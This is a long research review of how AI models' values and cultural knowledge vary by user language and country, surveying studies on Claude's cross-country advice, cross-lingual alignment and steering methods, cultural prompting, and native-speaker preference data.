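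Anthropic compares Claude to a judge, a mediator or a civil servant, who serves people on all sides of contested questions. By default, Claude should give balanced information in neutral terms and not volunteer an opinion on a subject such as abortion. This applies to questions on which reasonable, informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should state the answer plainly, even to people who won't welcome it.

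Anthropic does not specify how Claude's answers should differ between languages such as Hindi and Russian. It acknowledged this gap in July 2026, when its study of real conversations found that the values Claude expresses shift with the prompt language. The principle of helping people "on their own terms" doesn't settle the question, because a request for advice often involves someone else whose terms are different. For example, a parent asking for advice about a son may be thinking of the family's reputation, while the son may be thinking about whether he can still come home.

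OpenAI's localization rule is therefore easier to check, but it mainly covers facts. Anthropic's principles cover more questions of value and leave far more to the model's judgment.

Google's public guidelines for its Gemini app resemble both in calling for several points of view on contested topics unless the user requests a particular one. Arthur Mensch's remarks about French and American values support having several developers, but they don't specify how Mistral's own models should treat a user in Senegal. The Chinese government draws part of the line itself by requiring generated content to embody core socialist values, so a Chinese developer that adopted OpenAI's rule on objectivity could follow it only on topics where the regulator had no view.

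### Testing whether models follow the rules

OpenAI admits that its models don't fully follow the Spec. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, measured compliance with 596 short conversations covering 225 of the Spec's clauses. GPT-5 Thinking graded each reply from 1 to 7, and only a 6 or 7 counted as compliant. GPT-4o complied 72 percent of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89 percent and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking 87 percent.

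Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because the scores don't weight prompts by importance or by how often such situations come up. The test also has fewer than three prompts per clause, most of them simple everyday requests, and the results are broken down by model and section but not by language or country. A model could therefore score 89 percent and still regularly break the rule on localization. *SpecEval* (2025), an outside study, also found significant gaps between models' behavior and their developers' published specifications.

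### Claude's advice to users in 12 countries

*Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?* (Pourdavood, 2026) is the most direct test of whether a model changes its stance when a user names a country, because it kept the same English prompts and varied only the country.

The study used 55 questions from the World Values Survey, chosen mainly because countries disagree about them most. The questions cover moral issues, gender and family, religion, tolerance, politics and the economy. Pourdavood put each one to Claude Sonnet 4 in two forms. In the survey form, Claude had to pick the option that best represented its view, five times per question. In the advice form, someone described a personal dilemma involving the same value. For the question on homosexuality, a parent from a traditional family wrote that their 19-year-old son had just said he was gay. The grandparents wanted the parent to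 tell him it was wrong, the parent's wife wanted to support him, and the parent was torn.

Claude received each request for advice once without a country and once for each of 12 countries, which the request named in an opening sentence such as "I'm writing to you from Egypt". The countries were Egypt, Sweden, Germany, the United States, Australia, France, Spain, Japan, South Korea, India, Bangladesh and Nigeria. Another copy of Claude then read all 715 replies, placed the position each one implied on the original survey scale, and classified how openly the reply took a side.

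#### Positions that barely moved

Naming a country made almost no difference to the positions. Pourdavood measured the changes as effect sizes, which express a shift relative to the spread of the scores. The average was 0.108 and the largest, for Bangladesh, was 0.174, both below the 0.2 that researchers conventionally call a small effect. No country's overall shift was statistically significant.

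Claude's answers showed faint signs of adaptation. For the 11 countries with survey data, the score changed in 138 of 545 question-country pairs, and 60 percent of those changes were toward the country's own values. Some of the changes are probably random variation, because Claude answered each version only once.

Pourdavood concludes that Claude adjusted its framing to the country while keeping its position. The evidence for the adjusted framing is weak, because Claude used largely the same mix of approaches for Egypt and Nigeria as for Sweden and Germany. Its approach varied much more by topic. Claude gave a direct recommendation in 80 percent of replies on gender and family, but in only 13 percent of those on moral issues such as abortion and euthanasia, where it usually presented several views and leaned toward one. Across all topics, it left the matter to the user's culture or values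 in 3.5 percent of replies.

#### Answers beyond every national average

Pourdavood also compared the survey answers with results from 90 countries. Claude's answers correlated most strongly with those of Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand (about 0.85) and least with those of Libya and Pakistan (just under 0.3). The United States ranked 14th. On 31 of the 47 questions with enough repeated answers to analyze, Claude's position lay outside the range of the 90 national averages.

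| Question | Claude's answer | Range of national averages |
|---|---|---|
| Is homosexuality justifiable? (10 = always) | 10 | 1.12 to 9.02 |
| Is it justifiable for parents to beat children? (1 = never) | 1 | 1.23 to 6.01 |
| Should incomes be more equal? (1 = fully agree) | 2 | 4.37 to 9.37 |
| Would you object to drug addicts as neighbors? (1 = yes, 2 = no) | 2 | 1.01 to 1.64 |

This comparison is a better guide to which way Claude leans than to how strongly. A national average reaches the end of a scale only if everyone in the country chooses that end, whereas one person can easily choose a 10. The question about neighbors had only two options, both outside the range of national averages, so any single respondent would count as more extreme than every country. Pourdavood acknowledges that the ends of the scales may exaggerate the result, and that people often hedge where a model told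 to pick its best option doesn't.

Claude leaned the same way when Pourdavood removed the instruction to complete a survey. It refused 44 percent of the time instead of 15 percent, but on the 33 questions it answered both with and without the instruction, its answers correlated at 0.98. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, gave much the same answers as Sonnet.

The study has other limits. Its questions were chosen because countries disagree about them, so it can't show how Claude handles ordinary ones. It also used Claude to judge Claude's replies, which is a risk. A human coder who checked 40 of the replies agreed closely with Claude's judgments, but Pourdavood notes that the coder and Claude may share a Western perspective. The two models date from May and October 2025, before the current constitution, so the study tests the results of Anthropic's earlier training. Nor can it separate the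 effects of the constitution from those of the training data. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté found a similar lean in models from several companies and continents, so a constitution is probably not the main cause.

### Good judgment or a fixed bias?

A defender of Claude can argue that it behaved as it should. The parent asked what to do about a son, and the son needs his parents' support whether they live in Stockholm or Lagos. If Claude had sided against him because the parent wrote from Egypt, it would have been acting on a stereotype, not on anything the parent asked for. Giving answers outside the range of national averages isn't a fault in itself either. The average for beating children is above 1 in every country because some people everywhere approve of it, and a model shouldn't express slight approval just to match that average.

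Pourdavood's worry is also reasonable. Training text that is mostly English already leans toward one set of values, and people from the same culture then choose the principles that are supposed to correct it. The earlier constitution included instructions to choose the response that is "least discriminatory" or "most supports equality". These instructions set no limit, so a model that applies them consistently may take the most extreme position on every question. A user in Dhaka would get sympathy, an acknowledgment that families differ, and the same conclusion as a user in Sydney, and the considerate tone could hide how little her circumstances had affected the advice.

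Each argument is stronger for some questions than for others. Opposing military takeovers and the beating of children requires only the kind of minimal morality that Walzer thinks societies share, so a model has good reason to oppose them everywhere. But no basic right settles how equal incomes should be, and people within every country disagree about it, which makes Claude's 2 out of 10 a political opinion. The same is true of leaning toward one side on abortion or euthanasia. Under its newer constitution, Claude should be reticent on such questions, so if current models still lean, they fall short of Anthropic's own standard as well as Pourdavood's.

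The study's scores record the position a reply takes but not its practical advice, which is also part of good adaptation. A reply that told a parent in Nigeria not to tell anyone outside the household that their son is gay, because gay sex is a crime there, could get the same score as one that ignored the law. The scores therefore can't establish Pourdavood's claim that users in Bangladesh and Sweden receive the same guidance despite their different laws. The raw replies are public, so someone could read the 12 answers to the question from a gay son's parent and see whether those for Nigeria and Egypt mention the legal danger. If they don't, Claude failed to make an adaptation that even its defenders would expect.

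## What is lost when a model is trained to answer alike in every language?

Training a model to answer alike in every language usually improves its general knowledge, but it can make the model worse at questions whose answers depend on where people live. The loss varies with the method, especially with whether the model learns to copy its English answers into other languages. Most of the evidence concerns facts and customs, which are easier to score than moral stances.

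### Why developers want answers to match

Some differences between a model's answers in different languages are plainly mistakes. If a model answers the same multiple-choice question about Mongolia differently in Mongolian and English, at least one answer is wrong. In *MMA-ASIA*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) looked for such mistakes with 27,000 questions about the cultures of eight Asian countries. Local experts wrote the questions in their own languages and checked the English translations.

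The measure ignores whether an answer is right and records only whether it stays the same. For each question, it takes every possible group of $s$ languages and calculates the share of groups in which all the answers agree, then averages over the $N$ questions:

$$\text{Consistency}_s = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\text{groups of } s \text{ languages that agree on question } i}{\text{all groups of } s \text{ languages for question } i}.$$

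The average across models was 48 percent. Claude Sonnet 4 gave the same answer in Mongolian and English to 65.2 percent of the questions about Mongolia, and every open model did so for less than half. Agreement fell further with each added language. On questions about Singapore, English answers matched the Chinese, Malay and Tamil ones 55 to 64 percent of the time, but no model gave the same answer in all four languages more than 45 percent of the time. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better.

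Models often answered better in English when the local language had little training text. For Chinese and Japanese, that advantage shrank or reversed, partly because some local terms have no settled English equivalent. A developer who wants the same answer in every language therefore can't assume the English answer is the right one to copy.

### Making a model's internal states more alike

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. For each token, every layer passes the next one a new list of numbers, which is the model's internal state for that token. According to research that Han and colleagues review, the middle layers convert text from any language into a largely shared form that is closest to English, and the last layers convert it back.

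This shared form lets a model use in Korean what it learned in English. Cross-lingual representation alignment is meant to strengthen it by making the model's internal states for a Korean sentence and its English translation more alike. Researchers still pursue this because it can work well. *Cross-Lingual Representation Alignment by Token-Level Optimal Transport in a Language-Agnostic Space* (2026) matches the states token by token instead of sentence by sentence and reports accuracy gains of up to 11.2 points.

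Users need the same answer in every language to a question such as how much of the body is water. Consistency causes problems when the answer depends on context. If a user hasn't mentioned where they live, the model guesses the context from the language, so the content of the answer is $g(q, \hat{c}(l))$. Making the internal states alike across languages removes much of the information about $l$, so the guess becomes more similar for everyone. Since most of these methods pull other languages toward English, the model is likely to guess an American or British context.

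### Two axes and four methods

Han and colleagues measured the gain and the loss together, on what they call the transfer-localization plane. Transfer is the change in accuracy on Global MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects with about 14,000 questions per language. Localization is the change in accuracy on BLEnD, a test of everyday cultural knowledge about topics such as food, holidays and work in many countries. They removed mentions of the country, such as "in Greece", from the BLEnD questions, so the language of the question was the only clue to the country. They call a fall in localization "cultural erasure", a term that can also refer to a much wider harm to a group.

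Researchers applied four methods to Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model with 48 layers, and tested it in Spanish, Indonesian, Korean, Greek, Chinese and Arabic.

The simplest method, multilingual instruction tuning, is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on translations. Han and colleagues used Google Translate to translate 6,000 English requests and their responses into the six other languages. The model's internal states for different languages tend to converge as it learns to give the same responses in all seven, although the method doesn't act on those states directly.

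Middle-layer alignment alternates fine-tuning with a second exercise that does act on the states. Averaging the states at layer 24 over a whole sentence gives one vector $h$ per sentence, and training adjusts the model to reduce

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{\exp(\cos(h_{\text{src}}, h_{\text{tgt}}))}{\sum_{b \in \mathcal{B}} \exp(\cos(h_{\text{src}}, h_b))}.$$

Here $h_{\text{src}}$ is the vector for a sentence, $h_{\text{tgt}}$ is the vector for its translation, and $h_b$ is the vector for each candidate in the batch $\mathcal{B}$, including the translation. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Suppose the batch contains only the translation and one unrelated sentence. If both have a cosine of 0.5, the fraction is one half and the loss is 0.69. If training raises the translation's cosine to 0.8 and lowers the unrelated sentence's to 0.2,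 the fraction rises to 0.65 and the loss falls to 0.44. The formula applies in the same way to sentences on any topic, whether chemistry or breakfast.

Cross-lingual optimization trains a model on preference data. Given a Korean question, the model learns to prefer the Korean response to its English counterpart, and given an English question, it learns the reverse. The aim is to transfer the model's English abilities to Korean without having it answer Korean questions in English.

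English steering needs no training. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's internal states while it runs, to push its answers one way. To find one that points toward English, Han and colleagues compared the states for about 100 questions in English with those for the same questions in another language, and averaged the differences:

$$v_{\text{EN}} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(x_{\text{EN}},\, x_{\text{XX}}) \in S} \big(h(x_{\text{EN}}) - h(x_{\text{XX}})\big), \qquad \tilde{h}(x) = h(x) + \gamma\, v_{\text{EN}}.$$

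$S$ is the set of question pairs, $\tilde{h}(x)$ is the adjusted state, and $\gamma$ is the strength of the adjustment. The vector was added at layer 20 with $\gamma = 2$.

### What the model gained and lost

At baseline, Gemma answered 58.9 percent of the general questions correctly and 47.6 percent of the cultural ones. The table gives the average changes in percentage points.

| Method | General knowledge (transfer) | Cultural knowledge (localization) |
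|---|---|---|
| Multilingual instruction tuning | +0.9 | −0.7 |
| Middle-layer alignment | +2.3 | −2.7 |
| Cross-lingual optimization | +1.9 | −3.4 |
| English steering | +0.3 | −0.6 |

On average, the two methods that improved general knowledge the most also reduced cultural knowledge the most, but the losses varied widely by language. Middle-layer alignment lowered cultural knowledge scores by 6.1 points in Greek but only 0.2 in Spanish, while cross-lingual optimization lowered them by 7.2 points in Arabic and 0.7 in Chinese.

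About 40 percent of the BLEnD questions include an option that fits the United States or Britain. With all three training methods, the model chose that option more often as training went on, so English answers were probably displacing local ones.

The training data may contribute to this loss as much as the internal states do. All three methods used translations of the same English conversations, so the Arabic responses were originally written for English speakers. Such data can't teach a model that a question sometimes deserves a different answer in Arabic. Many researchers take for granted that one answer fits every language. Bui and colleagues found that researchers who favor consistent medical answers assume this without proving it, and that one Japanese medical benchmark treats English answers as correct. But the data can't be the whole explanation, because English steering involved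 no training and still slightly reduced the model's cultural knowledge.

The measured loss also depends on which country's answers count as correct for each language, such as Spain's for Spanish, Algeria's for Arabic and South Korea's for Korean. If training made the model stop assuming that everyone who writes in Spanish lives in Spain, its score would fall, and this would count as cultural erasure even though users in Mexico might be better off. But this can't account for all of the loss. Middle-layer alignment did the most damage in Greek, and most Greek speakers live in Greece, so the language is a good clue to the country.

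### Steering at two depths

To find out whether the missing knowledge was still somewhere in the model, Han and colleagues added a second steering vector, using a technique from Veselovsky and colleagues. It comes from pairs of questions that differ only in whether they mention the cultural context, such as the country:

$$v_{\text{LOC}} = \frac{1}{|S'|}\sum_{(x_{\text{con}},\, x_{\text{decon}}) \in S'} \big(h(x_{\text{con}}) - h(x_{\text{decon}})\big).$$

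Adding this localizing vector moves the model toward the state it would be in if the user had given the context.

How well each vector worked depended heavily on the layer. In the model with multilingual instruction tuning, the localizing vector raised accuracy on BLEnD by 1.2 points at layer 20 and by 7.6 points at layer 28. The English vector worked best at layer 20.

The angle between the two vectors helps explain why. In shallower layers they lie along nearly the same line, so adding one also moves the state along the other. At layer 28 they are close to perpendicular, and adding the localizing vector hardly changes how close the state is to English. Han and colleagues therefore combined the two in what they call "surgical steering", adding the English vector at layer 20 and the localizing vector at layer 28.

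| Model | General, before | General, after | Cultural, before | Cultural, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma | 58.9 | 59.4 | 47.6 | 55.4 |
| Multilingual instruction tuning | 59.7 | 60.1 | 46.9 | 54.4 |
| Cross-lingual optimization | 60.8 | 61.0 | 44.3 | 50.9 |

Both kinds of knowledge improved in all three models. With cross-lingual optimization, cultural accuracy rose to 50.9 percent, higher than the original model's accuracy without steering. Han and colleagues still conclude that some cultural nuance is "irrevocably lost", because the original model reaches 55.4 percent with the same steering, 4.5 points higher.

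The gap shows that these vectors at these layers don't restore everything, so "irrecoverable" is too strong a word. The layers came from experiments on the model with multilingual instruction tuning, and other layers might suit the other models better. A more direct test would name the country in the question. If the trained model then did as well as the original on questions that mention Greece, it would still have the knowledge, and training would only have changed its default answers when no country is named.

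Some of the improvement may also be specific to the test, since Han and colleagues derived the localizing vector from some BLEnD questions and measured its effect on others. A developer who uses this method still has to choose a country. The Spanish question pairs named Spain, so the steering would probably suit a user in Madrid better than one in Mexico City.

### Copying from the more reliable language

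A model can be trained to answer alike in every language without using its English answers as the standard. In *Cross-Lingual Consensus*, Soegeng, Sutanto and Nguyen (2026) chose which language to copy from based on the model's own steadiness.

They had Llama 3.1 8B write questions about customs in different countries and answer each one several times in English and several times in the local language. Software turned every answer into an embedding $e(a)$, and the consistency of language $\lambda$ was the average similarity between pairs of its $N$ answers:

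$$C^{\lambda} = \frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos\big(e(a_i^{\lambda}),\, e(a_j^{\lambda})\big).$$

For each question, the language with the higher score counted as the stronger. The training target for the weaker language was a translation of the stronger language's most typical answer, together with the model's own critique of its weaker answer. This produced about 5,000 cultural examples without human labels.

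Average accuracy on BLEnD questions in English rose from 53.6 to 58.9 percent, with gains for all 16 countries and regions. Soegeng and colleagues report the improvement as 5.03 percent, slightly less than the difference between these averages. When they chose the target answer at random instead of by consistency, accuracy reached only about 56 percent, so more than half of the gain came from choosing the language in which the model answered more consistently.

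The benefit went mainly to people who write in English. In the local languages, average accuracy barely moved, from 45.7 to 45.9 percent. Accuracy in Spanish rose by 9.4 points for Spain and 5.4 for Mexico, but it fell by 3.1 points in Assamese and from 4.2 to 1.7 percent in Amharic. Soegeng and colleagues blame the declines on a shortage of training examples in the smaller languages. That explanation works less well for Chinese, where accuracy fell by 4.4 points.

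General knowledge also declined slightly, with a 1.4-point drop on Global MMLU, so the trade-off was the reverse of the one Han and colleagues found. Consistent answers can also be false, as when a model keeps repeating a stereotype.

### Training the answers instead of the states

A developer can also leave the internal states alone and train the answers themselves to agree. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency*, developed a method for this called direct consistency optimization, and tested it on 26 languages. If translation were perfect, the trained model's probability of giving answer $y$ to question $x$ would be proportional to

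$$\rho(y \mid x)\cdot \rho(y' \mid x')^{\beta},$$

where $\rho$ is the original model, $x'$ and $y'$ are the same question and answer in the other language, and $\beta$ sets how much the other language counts.

Training a model to answer alike in every language works well for facts, but it can erase a custom. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Cross-Lingual Consistency Enhancement Methods in Multilingual Language Models*, Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026) use the example of whether to leave a tip after a restaurant meal, where the expected answer is yes in English and no in Japanese. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the original model says yes with a probability of 0.9 in English and 0.2 in Japanese. With $\beta = 1$, yes scores 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 and no scores 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, so the trained model says yes about 69 percent of the time in both languages. Its Japanese answer is now usually wrong,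 because the original model gave yes in English a higher probability (0.9) than no in Japanese (0.8).

The conflict goes away if both versions mention that the restaurant is in Tokyo. Resck and colleagues therefore train models for agreement between languages while holding the user's stated identity fixed.

The value of $\beta$ can also differ between two languages, so that the model's answers in one stay nearly the same and its answers in the other move toward them. Liu and colleagues use this to make answers in smaller languages more consistent with those in larger ones, without making the answers in the larger ones worse. This makes sense for questions about chemistry, but for questions about customs it would mostly change the answers in the smaller language.

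#### How the methods compare

Qi and colleagues compared several methods on three small open models. Direct consistency optimization was the most reliable. When they trained on all the languages together, it raised consistency by 7 to 20 points for every model on every general-knowledge test. Training a model toward the answer most languages agree on also raised consistency every time, but by less than 2.5 points, since that answer was correct only 39 to 60 percent of the time.

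INCLINE, a method that transforms internal states while the model runs, mostly failed. In one case the model began to choose nearly the same letter for every question, which raised consistency by 26.5 points but lowered accuracy by 27.2. This would have looked like a success if only consistency had been measured.

The effects on cultural knowledge were mixed. Training for consistency did no systematic harm on GeoMLAMA, a small test of local facts with fixed answer options. When Qi and colleagues tested one model using only questions whose right answer differs between languages, the largest drop was 1.5 points. On BLEnD, they removed the country from the questions and let the models write their own answers. Seven of the nine average changes in languages other than English were smaller than one point, but Gemma 3 4B lost 4.3 points after training on commonsense questions.

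Qi and colleagues found that a simple classifier could separate cultural questions from universal ones, using either their wording or the model's internal states. This separation may explain why training on universal questions did so little damage to the model's answers to cultural ones, although the classifier could be relying on superficial differences between the two sets.

Cultural knowledge may have survived because the training had little effect outside its own subject. Training on simple factual associations, for instance, hardly improved consistency on academic questions. A method that made a model consistent on every subject could do more harm.

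### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from whether the test questions name a country. Han and colleagues removed the country from theirs, so their test measures what a model assumes when the language is the only clue. Soegeng and colleagues asked their questions in English and had to name the country, because otherwise a Greek and a Korean answer could both be right. A model can therefore learn more about Greek customs and still become less likely to assume that someone who writes in Greek lives in Greece.

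The direction of copying also matters. The methods that Han and colleagues tested rely on English states or translated English responses, whereas Soegeng and colleagues used the local-language answer to correct the English one when the local-language answer was steadier.

Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *The Masked Advantage*, give a reason to let the local language lead on local matters. They tested about 80 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, in 13 languages besides English. They estimated each model's ability $\theta$ on a scale that allows for the difficulty of the questions, then compared questions about local culture with universal ones:

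$$\text{KnowledgeGap} = \big(\theta^{\text{cultural}}_{\text{local}} - \theta^{\text{cultural}}_{\text{English}}\big) - \big(\theta^{\text{universal}}_{\text{local}} - \theta^{\text{universal}}_{\text{English}}\big).$$

The subscripts give the language of the question. The second bracket measures how much weaker the model generally is in the local language, so subtracting it leaves the advantage that the language gives on local culture. For Chinese, the average difference was 0.48 in favor of Chinese on cultural questions and 0.44 in favor of English on universal ones, a gap of 0.92. The gap was positive for 98 percent of model-language combinations.

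Making a model's answers in another language more like its English ones can therefore help with the general weakness while reducing this special access to local knowledge. In a model that handles Telugu or Nepali poorly, the help may well outweigh the loss. But GPT-5.4 and the other leading models in the study already answered most cultural questions better in the local language, so the same training would probably help them less and remove more local knowledge. The training experiments all used fairly small open models, so they don't show how large the loss would be in a leading one.

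Translation may have inflated the 98 percent figure somewhat. The universal questions were translated from English and the cultural ones from the local language, so awkward translations would lower performance in the local language on universal questions and in English on cultural ones. Both errors would widen the gap. Zhang and colleagues limited the problem by having native speakers check the English translations of the cultural questions and keeping only the good ones.

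### From customs to moral stances

Unlike the questions in BLEnD and Global MMLU, the question of how a parent should respond to a gay son has no answer key. A model can know that most people in Uganda disapprove of homosexuality and still advise the parent to support him. Whether a model's BLEnD score falls or stays stable, the score therefore doesn't show whether its stance has become more American.

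Losing local knowledge can still make a model's moral advice worse. A parent in Seoul may need a Korean support group and advice on how to raise the subject with the grandparents. A model that has learned to translate its English reply could keep the right stance but recommend an American hotline.

Less may be lost by making a model's moral stance uniform across languages than by making its treatment of customs uniform. *One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found that the moral judgments of 13 open models differed considerably between languages, but that their reasoning was much more alike. Utilitarian reasoning, which weighs overall benefits and harms, dominated in five of the six languages. The values that models associated with a language matched those of its speakers only sparsely and inconsistently. A local language gives a model real information about customs. But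 much of the variation in its moral judgments seems to reflect nobody's values in particular, so removing that part would take little from the language's speakers.

Steering may work on values as well as on facts. In *Same Values, Different Languages?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a set of dilemmas in six languages, each with one choice that upholds a value such as integrity or patriotism and another that puts personal or short-term gain first. They computed a steering vector for each value by averaging the difference between a model's internal states for the two kinds of choice. Vectors derived from Chinese also strengthened support for the values in the other five languages. Before steering, Mistral 7B supported the values much less in Chinese than in English, and steering narrowed the difference by raising support far more in Chinese.

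A developer could use such a vector to keep a model's stance consistent across languages, and a government could use it to spread its own views. The study's 12 values are those on the Chinese government's official list of core socialist values, and its scenarios draw on reports in *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper. The dilemmas are fairly easy, since few people defend selfishness at the expense of integrity. It is uncertain whether steering would work as well on divisive issues such as abortion.

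Aligning a model's representations across languages could also reduce the variety of its answers for everyone, including English speakers. Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models*, had models reason in one of 15 languages and then reply in English. On one set of open-ended questions, reasoning in a language other than English raised the share of distinct answers by 5 to 8 points on average. The gain was larger for languages whose internal states were further from English, and combining several languages covered a wider range of values. If the variety depends on that distance, aligning the representations would reduce the variety. Xu and Zhang changed only the language of reasoning, not the models' training, so their results don't show whether this happens.

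## How can a model be trained to respond to context and not just to language?

A model needs two separate skills to respond to context. It has to use what people tell it about their situation, and it has to stop treating their language as a substitute for that information. In the earlier notation, its guess $\hat{c}$ should depend on what the user has said and much less on $l$. Most of the proposed methods teach only one of these skills.

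### Naming a country in the prompt

The easiest method is to add a sentence to the prompt without changing the model. Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, called this cultural prompting and tried it on five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o. They told each model that it was an average human being born and living in a given country, then asked it ten questions from the World Values Survey and its European counterpart. The answers place a country or a model on a map with two axes, one running from survival to self-expression values and the other from traditional to secular values. The distance between two points shows how much the values differ.

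Across 107 countries and territories, telling GPT-4o to answer as someone from a given country reduced the average distance between its answers and that country's from 2.42 to 1.57. The distance fell from 4.10 to 0.36 for Jordan but rose from 0.20 to 2.43 for Finland, which GPT-4o had already matched closely without the prompt. The prompt left its answers about as far from Finland's as they had originally been from the average country's. Across the three GPT-4 models, the prompt improved the match for 71 to 81 percent of countries and did nothing or made it worse for the rest.

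Later results are just as uneven. In *The American Ghost in the Machine*, Luther and Brown (2025) found that seven of eight models moved toward a culture when the researchers named it, but that the models had trouble with Japan and China. In *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025), GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 adapted to China while GPT-5 and two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek did not, so a newer or more local model isn't necessarily easier to steer. *Whose Norms?* (2026) reports slightly better matches for India and the United States and worse ones for Britain and South Africa. *Is It Bad to Work All the Time?* (2025) found that naming a country gave GPT-4 no significant advantage when it wrote rules of thumb about social behavior.

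#### Stating, role-playing and forecasting

One difficulty is that a prompt can name a country as part of several different requests. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) tested these requests separately, using 101 questions derived from the World Values Survey with four recent models, in seven languages and for 13 countries. Some prompts used the language without naming a country. Others also said that the user was from the country, told the model to answer as if it were from there, or asked how someone from there would answer.

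The gap is the difference between the model's answer and the spread of human answers in that country, on a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows how much each prompt reduced this gap compared with asking the plain question in English. A negative number means the prompt widened the gap.

| Model | Language only | "I am from…" | "Answer as if you are from…" | "How would someone from… answer?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
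| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

The starting gaps were between about 0.31 and 0.37, so even the largest reduction is modest. But no prompt could bring the gap to zero, because a single answer can't match a divided population.

The language alone moved three of the four models slightly the wrong way, which is further evidence that language is a poor cue to values. GPT-5.4 was ten times better at forecasting what people in a country would say than at moving toward their views when a user mentioned living there. That weaker response to the user's location is a failure if the user wants a survey simulated, but it may be close to ideal if they want advice. The parent of a gay son needs a model that can predict how the grandparents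 will react, but doesn't need it to adopt their opinion because the parent mentioned a country.

The forecasts were best on topics where countries differ in obvious ways, especially religion. They were weak on trust in institutions and on democracy. For Britain, Canada and the United States, GPT-5.4 gained only 0.010 to 0.025. Small models built for one language did no better. On the Arabic questions, forecasts from Jais, an Arabic-focused model, moved slightly away from the survey results, while GPT-5.4's moved 0.114 closer to them.

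Even when a prompt specifies a culture, the language it is written in can also affect the response. *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses* describes models that judged the same signs of depression as more severe in English than in Chinese, and were more likely in English to suggest that a friend see a therapist. Naming a culture also changed the assessments, but the effect depended on the model. So naming a country in the prompt doesn't guarantee that a bilingual person will get the same advice about a friend in both languages.

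### Preferences from native speakers

A prompt can only draw on what the model has already learned. Developers can add to that knowledge with preference data from people who grew up in the relevant culture. The best-documented collection is *CARE* (Guo, Naous and colleagues, 2025), which contains 3,490 questions and about 31,700 responses on Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture.

Many of the questions came from existing datasets, after native speakers had removed generic ones such as how many hearts an octopus has. Few of the remaining questions covered social norms and everyday common sense, which locals seldom write down because everyone around them knows them. So Guo and colleagues asked international students to write more. The students searched social media for phrases like "culture shock" and "most surprised abroad", and wrote 646 new questions inspired by the posts.

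Native speakers then scored nine models' answers to each question from 1 to 10 for how well they fit local expectations. The highest- and lowest-scored answers became a preference pair, and most of the experiments trained on these pairs with direct preference optimization. For a question $x$ with a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, this method reduces the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\rho(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\rho(y_l \mid x)}\right),$$

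where $\rho$ is the original model, $\pi$ is the model in training, and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. At the start the two models are identical and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls to 0.63 with $\beta = 0.1$. The comparison with $\rho$ keeps the model from drifting far from where it began.

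The gains were mostly small. On the ten-point scale, Gemma 2 9B rose from 6.49 to 6.89 on Chinese culture, from 5.33 to 5.84 on Arab culture and from 5.09 to 5.28 on Japanese culture. CARE also beat general preference datasets that were 3 to 17 times larger. Guo and colleagues conclude that models that start out weak hardly improve. Mistral 7B fits this conclusion, rising from 3.53 to 3.61 on Chinese culture. Llama 3.1 8B does not fit it well, because it started nearly as low and had the largest gain of all, from 3.78 to 4.88.

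Bagheri Nezhad takes CARE and similar projects as evidence that cultural competence doesn't come automatically from adding more languages. But CARE does little to separate culture from language. In its main tests, questions about Chinese culture are in Chinese, those about Arab culture are in Arabic, and those about Japanese culture are in Japanese, so a model could do well by learning to give Arab answers to questions in Arabic. Such a model might not help a Moroccan who writes in French. Only two Arab annotators did the main scoring, which is very few for a category as broad as "Arab culture", though a third checked a sample and largely agreed with them.

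### Training a model on its own cultural knowledge

Annotators are expensive, and for many cultures nobody has hired any. *Self-Pluralising Culture Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Leng and colleagues, 2025) presents CultureSPA, which uses training data generated by the model itself instead of by annotators.

Llama 3 8B first wrote about 13,000 new survey questions modeled on 260 from the World Values Survey, then answered each one 19 times, once with no culture specified and once as a person from each of 18 countries. A question and its new answer went into a country's training set only if naming that country changed the answer. The researchers used the resulting 62,127 examples for ordinary supervised fine-tuning, with the country named in the prompt.

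This training can't teach the model new facts about Kenya or Thailand, but it can make the model more likely to use what it has already learned. The results fit that limit, since most of Llama 3's improvement came from naming the country in the prompt. On a 100-point measure of how well its answers match each country's most common ones, Llama 3 scored 62.29 with no country in the prompt and 66.22 with one. Training raised the second score to 67.29. Scores rose for 14 of the 18 countries and fell slightly for Ethiopia, Germany, China and New Zealand. Mistral 7B benefited more from the training, going from 61.7 to 65.6.

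Choosing the answers that changed mattered, because an answer that stays the same whatever the country is often the model's Western default. When the researchers trained on the same number of answers that had *not* changed, the match improved for countries such as Canada and Britain but got markedly worse for those in Asia and Africa.

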